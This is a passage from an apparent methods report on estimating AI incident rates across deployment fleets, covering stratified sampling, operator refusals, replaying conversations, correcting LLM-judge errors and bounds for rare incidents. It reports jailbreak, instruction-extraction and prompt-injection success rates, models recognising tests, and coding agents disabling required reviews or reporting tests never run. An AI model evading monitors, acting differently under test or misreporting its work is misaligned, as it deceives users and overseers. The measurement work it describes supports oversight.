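Suppose a host tests all 50 deployments in group A, 80 in group B and 70 in group C. It runs 10,000 sessions on each deployment in A and B, and 2,000 on each one in C. The total is 1.44 million sessions, compared with 55.5 million for testing the whole fleet. For now, assume the judge makes no mistakes.

| Group | Tested | Incidents found | Fleet incidents each one stands for | Estimated incidents per month | Variance from counting | Variance from differences between deployments |
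|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 50 | 10 | 120 | 1,200 | 144,000 | 0 |
| B | 80 of 500 | 40 | 37.5 | 1,500 | 56,250 | 94,500 |
| C | 70 of 5,000 | 28 | 71.4 | 2,000 | 142,857 | 225,371 |
| Fleet | 200 of 5,550 | 78 | | 4,700 | 343,107 | 319,871 |

The formula gives the weights. In group B, for example, each deployment handles six times as many sessions in a month as the host tested, and each tested deployment represents 6.25 deployments, so one incident counts as $6 \times 6.25 = 37.5$ incidents.

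The estimate equals the true total of 4,700 only because the example uses counts that match the true rates. An estimate from a real sample would differ, typically by about the standard error. Counting noise alone gives a standard error of $\sqrt{343{,}107} \approx 586$, and adding the differences between deployments in groups B and C raises it to $\sqrt{662{,}978} \approx 814$. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 3,100 to 6,300 incidents a month. Treating the 78 incidents as a plain Poisson count within each group would make the interval more than a quarter too narrow.

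Forgetting the weights would be worse. The unweighted average of the 200 measured rates is 9.5 per 100,000, which would imply 9,500 incidents a month.

A simple random sample of 200 deployments, with the same number of sessions per deployment, would have a standard error of about 2,960. The size-proportional design, with 112 deployments from B and 38 from C, would have a standard error of about 960. Most of the gain over the simple random sample comes from including group A with certainty, which both stratified designs do.

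These calculations use the true standard deviations, which a real analyst has to estimate from the spread of the measured rates. This is difficult when incidents are rare. If the rates in group C follow the gamma distribution from the first section, about 55 of the 70 tested deployments will show no incidents. The estimated spread then depends on the other 15 or so, so the standard error is quite uncertain.

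### Dividing the test budget

For a fixed budget, the best number of deployments to test in each group follows the rule

$$n_h \propto \frac{M_h \sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + \bar r_h / m_h}}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

where $c_h$ is the cost of testing one deployment in that group. In words, an analyst should test more deployments where there is more traffic, where measured rates vary more, and where testing is cheap. Statisticians call this *optimal* or *Neyman allocation*.

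If every deployment takes the same effort to test, the rule gives a sample size for group A slightly larger than the group itself. Testing all 50 deployments in A leaves 150 to choose from B and C, and the best split is 63 from B and 87 from C. This lowers the standard error only slightly, from 814 to 797. The rule depends on the rates and spreads that the test is supposed to measure, but a rough guess from a small pilot is usually good enough because small departures from the best split barely increase the standard error.

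Deciding where to spend additional money matters more. Doubling the sessions on all of group A would take 500,000 more sessions and lower the standard error to about 769. Testing 50 more deployments in group C would take only 100,000 and lower it to about 713. The comparison leaves out the cost of getting access to each new deployment, though, and that may be the larger expense. Where access to one deployment costs $k$ times as much as running and judging one session, the best number of sessions per deployment is

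$$m_h = \sqrt{k \, \frac{\bar r_h}{\sigma_h^2}}$$

With $k = 5{,}000$, this gives 5,000 sessions for each deployment in group B and 2,500 for each one in C. Harder access justifies a longer test, but the number of sessions grows only with the square root of the effort needed to get access.

### Faults in a few deployments

A sample that estimates the total reasonably well can still miss a fault that affects few deployments. Suppose a fault affects 1% of the deployments in group C, or 50 out of 5,000. The chance that a random sample of $n$ deployments includes none of them is about $0.99^n$. For the 70 in the example, that is 49%. A 95% chance of including at least one requires a sample of 299 deployments, or slightly fewer after adjusting for the group's finite size.

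If the fault causes an incident in one of every hundred sessions, the 50 faulty deployments would add 1,000 incidents a month to the fleet's 4,700. About half of all samples would include no faulty deployments, and their estimates would be 1,000 too low on average. A sample with one faulty deployment would include about 20 incidents from that deployment's 2,000 sessions. Each would be counted as 71.4 incidents, adding about 1,430 to the estimate. The estimator is therefore right on average, but almost every sample gives an estimate that is either well below the true total or above it.

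An analyst who misses the fault couldn't tell from the 95% interval, because the interval reflects only the spread among the tested deployments. Finding the fault through more random sampling would take many more tests. If the sampling frame records something that goes with the fault, such as a shared ancestor or an outdated software version, a few tests in the right stratum would find it.

### Two samples of custom GPTs

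Researchers have drawn large random samples of customised assistants at least twice, both times from lists of custom GPTs. The models behind those GPTs are now old, so the percentages are out of date, but the study designs are still useful.

In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), Wei, Xue and two colleagues began with a list of 100,000 GPTs from an outside index. They sorted the GPTs into three bands by number of conversations (more than 1,000, 100 to 1,000, and fewer than 100). They then drew a total of 10,000 at random from the three bands and tried to make each one reveal its builder's instructions. Simple requests worked on 95.1% of them. Disguised requests, such as asking the GPT to spell-check or translate its instructions, brought the total to 98.8%.

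A pooled figure from a banded sample describes the whole list only if the analyst weights each band by its true size. The weights matter when rates differ between bands, but here they would barely change the figure. Even if each band supplied a third of the sample and every GPT that resisted came from the same band, more than 96% of the sampled GPTs in that band would have failed to resist.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 16,717 GPTs, about 5% of a dataset of 349,000. They could not reach 1,813 of these, and tried seven kinds of attack on the remaining 14,904. A role-playing story that asked for instructions for making explosives worked on 96.5% of the GPTs, a request for a phishing email on 91.2%, and a request for a message to trick someone into giving up a password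 on 80.1%. Telling the GPT to ignore all its rules worked on only 6.0%.

Judging by their figures for each category, they attacked about 4,650 GPTs, not 14,904. They tested all 4,248 in the seven named categories, such as writing and programming. The other 10,656 were in the groups "Other" and "None", and they tested only 200 from each: the 100 most popular, the 50 least popular and 50 at random. These two groups made up 71% of the GPTs but only 9% of those tested, and the headline percentages are not weighted to correct for this. For the password attack, 82% of GPTs in the named categories complied, compared with 55% of those tested in the other two groups. Weighting the groups by size lowers the overall figure from 80% to between 62% and 64%. This estimate is still rough, because most of the 400 were chosen by popularity rather than at random.

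The frame was also out of date. The dataset was from March 2024, and when Ogundoyin and colleagues refreshed its records in early 2025, the number of recorded conversations had risen from 2.5 million to 18 million, even without the unreachable GPTs. Using the old counts would have understated exposure by a factor of about seven.

Like the safety benchmarks, both studies measured only compliance with a handful of requests, not an incident rate. Wei and Xue also repeated each kind of attack up to ten times, so a GPT that complied once counts the same as one that always did. An incident rate depends on what users actually ask for, which remains unknown. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 had included a request for a phishing email. At a compliance rate of 91%, the GPTs in the second study would have written about 16,000 such emails over their 18 million conversations. If it was one in 100,000,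 they would have written about 160 at the same compliance rate.

The attack tests show that few builders had added effective protection. They also suggest that much of the weakness was already in the base model, since the same role-playing story worked on four of the eight OpenAI models that Ogundoyin and colleagues tested. Neither study covers accidents in ordinary use.

### Operators who refuse and operators who volunteer

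Dropping the 1,813 unreachable GPTs was correct if their builders had deleted them, since they were no longer part of the fleet, but it left out deployments still in use if the builders had only made them private. Testers may be unable to tell which happened from outside, a problem that every sample of deployments will face.

Testing a private deployment usually requires the operator's consent, and some operators will refuse. The resulting error in a group's mean rate is

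$$\text{error} = w \times (\bar r_{\text{tested}} - \bar r_{\text{refused}})$$

where $w$ is the share of operators who refuse. Sample size does not appear in it. In group C, suppose that 30% refuse and that their deployments have three times the incident rate of the others: 37.5 per 100,000 against 12.5. The overall mean is still 20, but the host measures 12.5. It then estimates 1,250 incidents a month for the group instead of 2,000, and 3,950 for the fleet instead of 4,700. Replacing each refuser with a willing operator restores the sample to 70 deployments and leaves the error exactly where it was.

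Operators may also refuse testing for reasons unrelated to safety. A hospital with an excellent safety record may refuse because of patient confidentiality. Evaluators therefore have to judge whether leaving out the operators who refuse makes the estimated incident rate too high or too low, although operators who know they have a problem have an obvious reason to keep testers out.

The host can report a range. If it assumes that the refusers' mean rate is between 0 and 100 per 100,000, group C causes between 875 and 3,875 incidents a month, before allowing for sampling error. The width of that range shows how much the estimate depends on the refusers. To narrow it, the host could pick a third of the refusers at random, try hard to persuade them with payment or stricter confidentiality, and give each one who agrees three times the usual weight. It can also compare refusers and participants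 on whatever the frame records, such as base model and traffic, and adjust the weights within matching groups. This adjustment works only if the refusers in each group have incident rates similar to those of the participants.

Audits limited to volunteers are harder to correct, because the weights depend on each deployment's chance of being included, which nobody knows. A large number of volunteers can make the problem worse, because the result looks precise. Suppose 1,000 of group C's operators volunteer and their mean rate is 12.5 per 100,000, while the other 4,000 average about 22. Treating the volunteers as a random sample gives an interval of about 1,040 to 1,460 incidents a month for the group, but the true figure is 2,000. The 70 randomly chosen deployments gave a much wider interval that did contain the true figure.

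This kind of selection can happen even when no one volunteers. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented fine-tunes, and this may have had a similar effect, since a developer who documents a model carefully may well have trained it carefully too.

A host can avoid most refusals by making random testing a condition of service before customers sign up. Researchers can test public assistants without asking, as both GPT studies did, and anyone can download a published fine-tune and run it. But the download doesn't include the operator's instructions, tools and permissions, so testing agents in particular may require the operator's cooperation.

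## Measuring the incident rate of a tested deployment

The test of 200 deployments assumed that the host could run sessions resembling real use and that its judge never made a mistake, but no real test fully meets either condition.

A tester can obtain sessions by writing scenarios, sampling recorded traffic, or replaying old conversations. Written scenarios can cover rare dangers, and they work even for a deployment that has no users yet. A random sample of recorded traffic represents real use, but only hosts and operators have the traffic, and a new deployment has none. In replay, a new model continues conversations that people had with an older one. This tests the new model on real requests before release, although the users in those conversations were responding to a different model.

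### Scenarios written for a test

*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work with files, web pages and other tools. It turned 76 office tasks into 328 cases, each with one planted danger, such as an uploaded document containing a hidden instruction to leak data. Each case was run once on each of 20 agents, which combined five models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68%) were unsafe by rules fixed in advance. In 4,344 runs (66%), the agent acted unsafely and also completed the task, so an operator who looked only at the finished work could easily have missed the problem.

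Every case in the benchmark contained an attack, so the 68%, like the benchmark scores discussed earlier, does not measure the incident rate in ordinary use. Attacks of this kind would cause about 6.8 incidents per 100,000 sessions if one session in 10,000 contained one, but fewer than 0.1 if one in a million did. The benchmark also does not cover accidents that happen without an attacker.

The 68% also depends on which attacks the researchers included. Hidden instructions led to unsafe behaviour in 98.7% of runs when they came in an add-on "skill" package, but in 46.5% when they came from an external tool service. (Both figures exclude safe runs with no sign that the agent had encountered the instructions.) Including more skill-package cases would probably have raised the overall figure. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult test conversations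 are "not representative of average production traffic".

Written scenarios are better suited to finding weaknesses and comparing agents. Qwen3.7-Plus was the safest model in every harness, but its unsafe rate by the same measure ranged from 58% to 64% across harnesses. This variation is a reason to test whole deployments rather than models alone.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the sessions from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

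Models can also think about being tested without being asked. In tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in 26.8% of sessions, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

A low measured rate of misbehaviour can be almost uninformative if the model recognises tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests more often. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that the low rates it had measured "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. Test recognition probably matters less for careless mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, than for deliberate misconduct.

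### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, developed a replay method called Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation up to and including that message.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the team has not yet defined.
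4. A judge model with fixed instructions counts each known kind of misbehaviour. Its rate among the replayed responses is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge counts the same misbehaviour in real traffic, and the team compares the results.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. It registered the forecasts before the model's release and revised them afterwards, once it had made the simulation more realistic. It had not yet looked at the real rates, so the revised forecasts were still blind. The team made its forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight.

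OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 across all these forecasts. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 responses, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Replay also predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. It was right in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Forecasts from a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for safety testing were right in 7 of the 13. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour tracked, replay was right 84% of the time.

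Some forecasts were much worse, and OpenAI describes the largest errors as roughly ten times the median. One involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later observed 35.2, an error factor of 21. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using the same model, they found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real system rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

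On the measure the team had registered, replay also failed to beat, on average, the simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Replay did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better on 8. A host may therefore need only last month's measured rate to forecast next month's for an unchanged deployment. Replay is more useful after a change of model.

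A measured rate can go out of date quickly. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although changes to OpenAI's instructions and safeguards may explain some of this variation.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000. A later section covers incidents too rare to appear in tests. The method replays one response at a time, so it gives rates per response, which need converting before comparison with rates per session.

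### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is harder to replay because it acts on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an untested agent act on the live systems could also cause the incidents the test is meant to count. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

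The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and results, and some read-only network services. A judge model tested the simulation's realism by comparing real and simulated continuations of the same session and trying to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time with the simplest simulator and 49.5% of the time with all the extra information, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When OpenAI later repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 42%.

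OpenAI now uses these simulations to compare models before release. It reports that on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This ratio doesn't give either model's incident rate. In the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI cautions that results from its own staff's use do not directly measure safety elsewhere. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

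### Replaying public conversations

Most outside testers have no private traffic to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators offered people free access to older OpenAI models in return for permission to publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic.

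Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. That is surprisingly accurate, given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old and many were very short. But about 5% of predictions were off by more than a factor of eleven. WildChat also contains little agent work, and for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to it, such as falsely reporting that a task was complete, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

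Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations. But they had no private traffic from the other developers, so they could not check the rates for those models.

Neither study tested models that customers or strangers had fine-tuned. The main experiments excluded traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and from OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on its models. A host could replay a customer's past conversations through that customer's new fine-tuned model, but the error factor of 1.5 might not hold. Public conversations are probably a poor substitute for those from a specialist deployment. A telecoms company's support agent, for example, handles few requests like those in WildChat.

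### Rates from real agent sessions

Recorded sessions avoid the problems of simulation, but the rates reported from them still differ greatly. A judge model checked 8,600 coding-agent transcripts, some from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from a research group's own work. It flagged severe *monitor evasion*, such as disabling a required review without permission, in 1.9% of sessions, and severe *overselling*, such as reporting tests that the agent had never run, in 1.8%. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, so the evasion rate depends heavily on whose sessions the sample included.

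Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They found 16,118 episodes, counting one only if the developer had corrected the agent or objected to what it did. The count therefore misses mistakes that developers fixed without comment. The sessions also came from developers who had made their records public, so private company projects are largely missing.

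The two analyses and the ChatGPT measurements by Williams and colleagues all include a form of misreporting by the AI:

| Evidence | What counts | Unit | Rate per 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT | Misrepresenting whether work is complete | Response | 259 |
| 8,600 coding transcripts | Severe overselling | Session with at least one case | 1,800 |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate reports by the agent that a developer objected to | Session, counting every episode | About 17,700 |

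The choice of unit alone could explain the difference between the first two rows. A session with seven responses has seven opportunities for misreporting, and seven times 259 is about 1,800. The underlying rates may still differ, because the coding figure counts only severe cases and the sessions involve different work. The third figure is higher partly because it includes minor episodes and can count several in one session.

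The severity threshold matters even more. Tang and colleagues found about 78,000 episodes of any kind per 100,000 sessions, 6,700 that damaged code or another part of the system, and 53 whose damage was hard to reverse. The last figure comes from only 11 episodes, and the judge matched the experts' severity ratings 64% of the time. If the judge had wrongly put one in a thousand milder episodes into this class, those errors alone would have produced 16 cases.

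Before comparing two incident rates, an analyst therefore has to apply the same definition, unit and severity threshold to both. The comparison also depends on how carefully the researchers checked the judge. Tang and colleagues had a model extract 29,896 possible episodes, then had it check the evidence for each one in a separate pass, and only 53.9% passed. Human experts reviewed 200 of the episodes that passed and confirmed 93% of them. Counting every episode from the first pass would have nearly doubled the total.

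### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can miss a real incident or flag a harmless session. Its *sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of sessions with an incident that it flags. Its *false-positive rate*, $f$, is the share of sessions without an incident that it flags. Many papers instead give the *specificity*, which is $1-f$. If a share $r$ of sessions contains an incident, the judge flags a share

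$$p = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

of all sessions. Solving for the true rate gives

$$r = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing which human labels to collect to make the interval as short as possible.

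Suppose 5 sessions in 100,000 contain an incident, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and raises 10 false alarms per 100,000 sessions. Per 100,000 sessions, the judge flags 4 real incidents and 10 harmless sessions, so under a third of its 14 flags are correct. The formula recovers the true rate, since $(14-10)/0.8 = 5$.

But if the analyst believes the judge raises 12 false alarms instead of 10, the estimate is $(14-12)/0.8 = 2.5$, half the true rate. This is the same as putting the judge's accuracy on harmless sessions at 99.988% instead of 99.990%. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. Using 0.7 instead of 0.8 raises it only from 5 to 5.7.

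Applying this judge to the test of 200 deployments gives the following results, using average counts:

| Group | Sessions tested | Real incidents | Flags | Monthly estimate from raw flags | True monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 10 | 58 | 6,960 | 1,200 |
| B | 800,000 | 40 | 112 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| C | 140,000 | 28 | 36 | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| Fleet | 1,440,000 | 78 | 206 | 13,760 | 4,700 |

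Treating every flag as an incident makes the fleet total almost three times too high. It also puts the groups in the wrong order. Group C causes the most incidents, but group A appears to cause the most because it has the most sessions in which the judge can raise a false alarm.

The correction fixes both problems if the host knows the judge's error rates. If the host instead assumes 12 false alarms per 100,000, the corrected fleet total falls to 2,200 a month, and group A's total falls below zero. Even a standard error of 1 per 100,000 in the false-positive rate adds a standard error of 1,250 incidents a month to the fleet total, more than the 814 from sampling. Testing more deployments with the same judge would not reduce this error.

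### How well anyone can know the error rates

Researchers usually measure a judge's error rates on a few hundred examples that people have labelled, which is enough when the behaviour is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used a judge to find similar pairs of comments by different reviewers of scientific papers. The judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-positive rate of about 3.2%. When it flagged fewer than 3.2% of the pairs in a set, the formula gave a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero. For an incident that occurs in 5 sessions out of 100,000, a test on 94 harmless sessions would be almost useless, because a judge with 10 false alarms per 100,000 sessions would almost certainly get all 94 right, and so would one with 50.

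Corrections based on few labels can fail even for common behaviour. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often AI recommenders suggested items missing from a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

An analyst can at least include this uncertainty in the interval. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) drew 200,000 plausible combinations of flagged rate, sensitivity and specificity, and applied the correction formula to each. The interval for the corrected difference between two test conditions included zero, so the paper did not treat the difference as established. This procedure still assumes that the labelled examples resemble the sessions the analyst is correcting for.

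That assumption is risky across a fleet, because a judge can make different mistakes on different models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the AI model Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which is zero for a judge that guesses, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models can even reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's biology tests, the corrected result confidently favoured the less accurate model.

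Fine-tuning can lead to false alarms from a safety judge. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, Llama Guard flagged meaningless single-letter replies as unsafe. In a fleet, a judge calibrated on ordinary assistants may similarly flag a deployment that routinely deletes files as part of its legitimate work.

### Having people check the judge

When incidents are rare, reviewing every flag is much easier than measuring the false-positive rate precisely. The judge in the example flags only 206 of 1.44 million sessions. People can review all 206 and discard the false alarms, leaving about 62 real incidents. With the sampling weights from the last section, these represent 3,760 incidents a month. The true total is 4,700, and the shortfall is entirely due to incidents the judge missed.

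Finding the missed incidents is harder. There are about 16 among the unflagged sessions, or one in roughly 92,000. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged sessions would have about a 2% chance of including one.

If the judge gives each session a score instead of a yes or no, reviewers can concentrate on sessions just below the threshold. Suppose 12 of the 16 missed incidents are among the 2,000 unflagged sessions with the highest scores. Reviewing those sessions would raise the number of confirmed incidents from 62 to 74 out of 78. The reviewers should also check a weighted random sample of the remaining sessions. The sample will probably contain no incidents, but if the judge consistently misses a common kind of incident, the sample would reveal it.

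The host can also plant known incidents in the records and see how many the judge flags. If it flags 40 out of 50, the estimated sensitivity is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.06. OpenAI has tested its monitor for internal agents on artificial cases, which are the only cases that have ever triggered the monitor's highest severity level. Planted incidents may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the measured sensitivity would be too high and the estimate of the true rate too low.

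Human reviewers make mistakes too. The two experts in Tang and colleagues' study agreed on the severity of damage in only 71% of cases. For incidents that leave evidence on the system, automatic checks can be more reliable than reviewers' judgement. Zhou and colleagues used rules written before the test to check the state of the agent's files and the records of its controlled services. A host could list every file that an agent deleted and ask reviewers only whether the user had authorised the deletion.

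### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a judge's verdicts on many sessions with human labels on a small random sample of them. It does not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The version that Fiedler tested estimates the rate as

$$\hat r = \bar y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar y_{\text{labelled}}$ is the incident rate that people found in the labelled sample, while $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{labelled}}$ are the rates at which the judge flagged sessions in the full set and in the labelled sample. The weight given to the judge, $\lambda$, is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

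Suppose the judge flags 3% of 100,000 sessions. In a random sample of 500 of these sessions, it flags 4%, while human reviewers find incidents in 3%. If $\lambda$ is 1, the estimate is $3\% + (3\% - 4\%) = 2\%$. The judge flagged one percentage point too many in the labelled sample, so the method subtracts one point from its overall rate. If the judge is poor, $\lambda$ moves towards zero and the estimate relies mainly on the human labels.

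In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on an LLM judge's raw scores. He shows how a judge with "substantial agreement" with people can produce a convincing but false result. His software requires at least 15 human labels, and he recommends using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and human ratings is at least 0.4. He considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

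The judge in the fleet example has a squared correlation of only 0.23, because false alarms outnumber the real incidents it flags. With prediction-powered inference, people would have to label almost 400,000 randomly chosen sessions to get a standard error of 1 per 100,000, compared with 500,000 without the judge. Random labelling therefore suits behaviour that occurs in a few per cent of sessions, such as severe overselling by coding agents. For rarer incidents, the host should review every flagged session and a weighted sample of the rest.

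The labelled sessions must also come from the population whose rate the host wants to estimate. To compare two deployments, the host needs enough labels from each. To estimate a fleet total, it can spread the labels across all the tested deployments, but it must weight each labelled session by the number of fleet sessions that session represents. This works even if the judge is more accurate on some deployments than on others.

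## Setting limits on incidents too rare to appear in tests

Suppose the host in the example also looked for something worse than an unauthorised deletion, such as an agent wiping a company's backups, and found no cases in its 1.44 million tested sessions. Agents in the fleet could still be wiping backups every month, even though the obvious estimate of the rate is zero. If they did so once in ten million sessions, the fleet would have ten such incidents a month, and the test would have an 87% chance of finding none.

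### The rule of three

If every session has the same chance $r$ of an incident, independently of the others, the probability that $n$ sessions pass without one is $(1-r)^n \approx e^{-nr}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting $e^{-nr} = 0.05$ gives $nr = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, so

$$r_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never occurred in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

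For the host, the upper limit is $3/1{,}440{,}000$, or about 0.21 incidents per 100,000 sessions, which is at most 208 incidents a month in a fleet with 100 million monthly sessions. This assumes the tested sessions were a random sample of all use, but group A handles 60% of the fleet's sessions and supplied only 35% of the tested ones. If rates can differ between groups, the host has to find the largest fleet total that would still produce no more than three expected incidents in the test. Under the sampling weights from the earlier test, each incident in group A represents 120 in the fleet, more than in any other group. The worst case therefore puts all three expected incidents in group A, which gives a limit of $3 \times 120 = 360$ a month.

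The host could have avoided this increase by dividing the 1.44 million sessions between the groups in proportion to use, which would have brought the limit back to 208. With the same 200 deployments, this would also have slightly lowered the standard error of the estimate for ordinary incidents, from 814 to 804.

The limit also assumes that the host would have noticed any incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who find zero events to ask how thorough the detection was. If the judge catches 80% of wiped backups, the limit rises from 360 to 450.

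The figure of 360 is not an estimate, because a fleet whose agents could never touch a backup would get the same figure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result should change someone's mind. A benchmark of 520 prompts is 77% as likely to come out clean at a harm rate of one in 1,000 as at one in 2,000, so a clean result hardly helps distinguish the two rates. A clean result can be strong evidence about more common harms, since it is about 14 times as likely at a rate of one in 200 as at one in 100.

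### When the fault is in a few deployments

Even 360 is too low if the fault is concentrated in a few deployments in group B or C, because the sample could miss all of them, as with the 1% fault described earlier.

Suppose 16 of the 500 deployments in group B each wipe a backup once in every hundred sessions. They would cause 9,600 incidents a month, yet about 6% of random samples of 80 deployments would include none of the 16. A 95% limit must allow for any fleet that would give a clean record more than 5% of the time, so the limit of 360 is valid only if the host can rule out such concentration. Running more sessions on the same 80 deployments would not help, because the rule of three applies to deployments as well as sessions, and 80 clean deployments only show that less than about $3/80$, or 4%, of the group is faulty.

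A hidden common cause can also mislead a tester about a single agent when the incident takes several steps. Testers often divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what failures at every milestone imply about a longer campaign. If the agent fails all ten trials at each of four milestones, the results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, assuming each failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

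This reasoning holds only if the agent's chance of success at each step stays under the tested limit, whatever has happened before. Suppose a task has two steps and the agent succeeds at each in 1% of tests. If the successes are independent, the agent completes both steps once in 10,000 tries. If some hidden condition makes both steps succeed in the same 1% of runs, the agent completes both once in 100 tries. Testing each step separately would give the same results in either case.

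### Test miles for self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rule of three requires about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The report concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe enough.

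Waymo's robotaxis have since driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). That is nearly RAND's figure of 275 million, which is enough only if nobody has died. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Far fewer miles are enough to compare rates of more common events. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. At that rate Waymo had about 64 crashes, which is plenty for a comparison.

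Ordinary use can likewise give a host far more evidence than a test. If the host could search all 100 million sessions in a month and found no wiped backups, its upper limit would be 3 wiped backups a month if the search missed nothing, or about 4 with a judge that catches 80% of cases. But customers bear the risk while the host gathers this evidence.

A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected that RAND's calculation leaves out everything about a car except its mileage. Cars are built with many precautions, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence people already had. The host can measure that added confidence with a Bayesian update like the one in the first section. Before the test, it might have been 90% sure that its backup permissions made the incident impossible, and given a 10% chance to group A's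 deployments causing 360 incidents a month. Seeing no incidents in the test would then cut that 10% to about 0.6%.

### Forecasting from near misses

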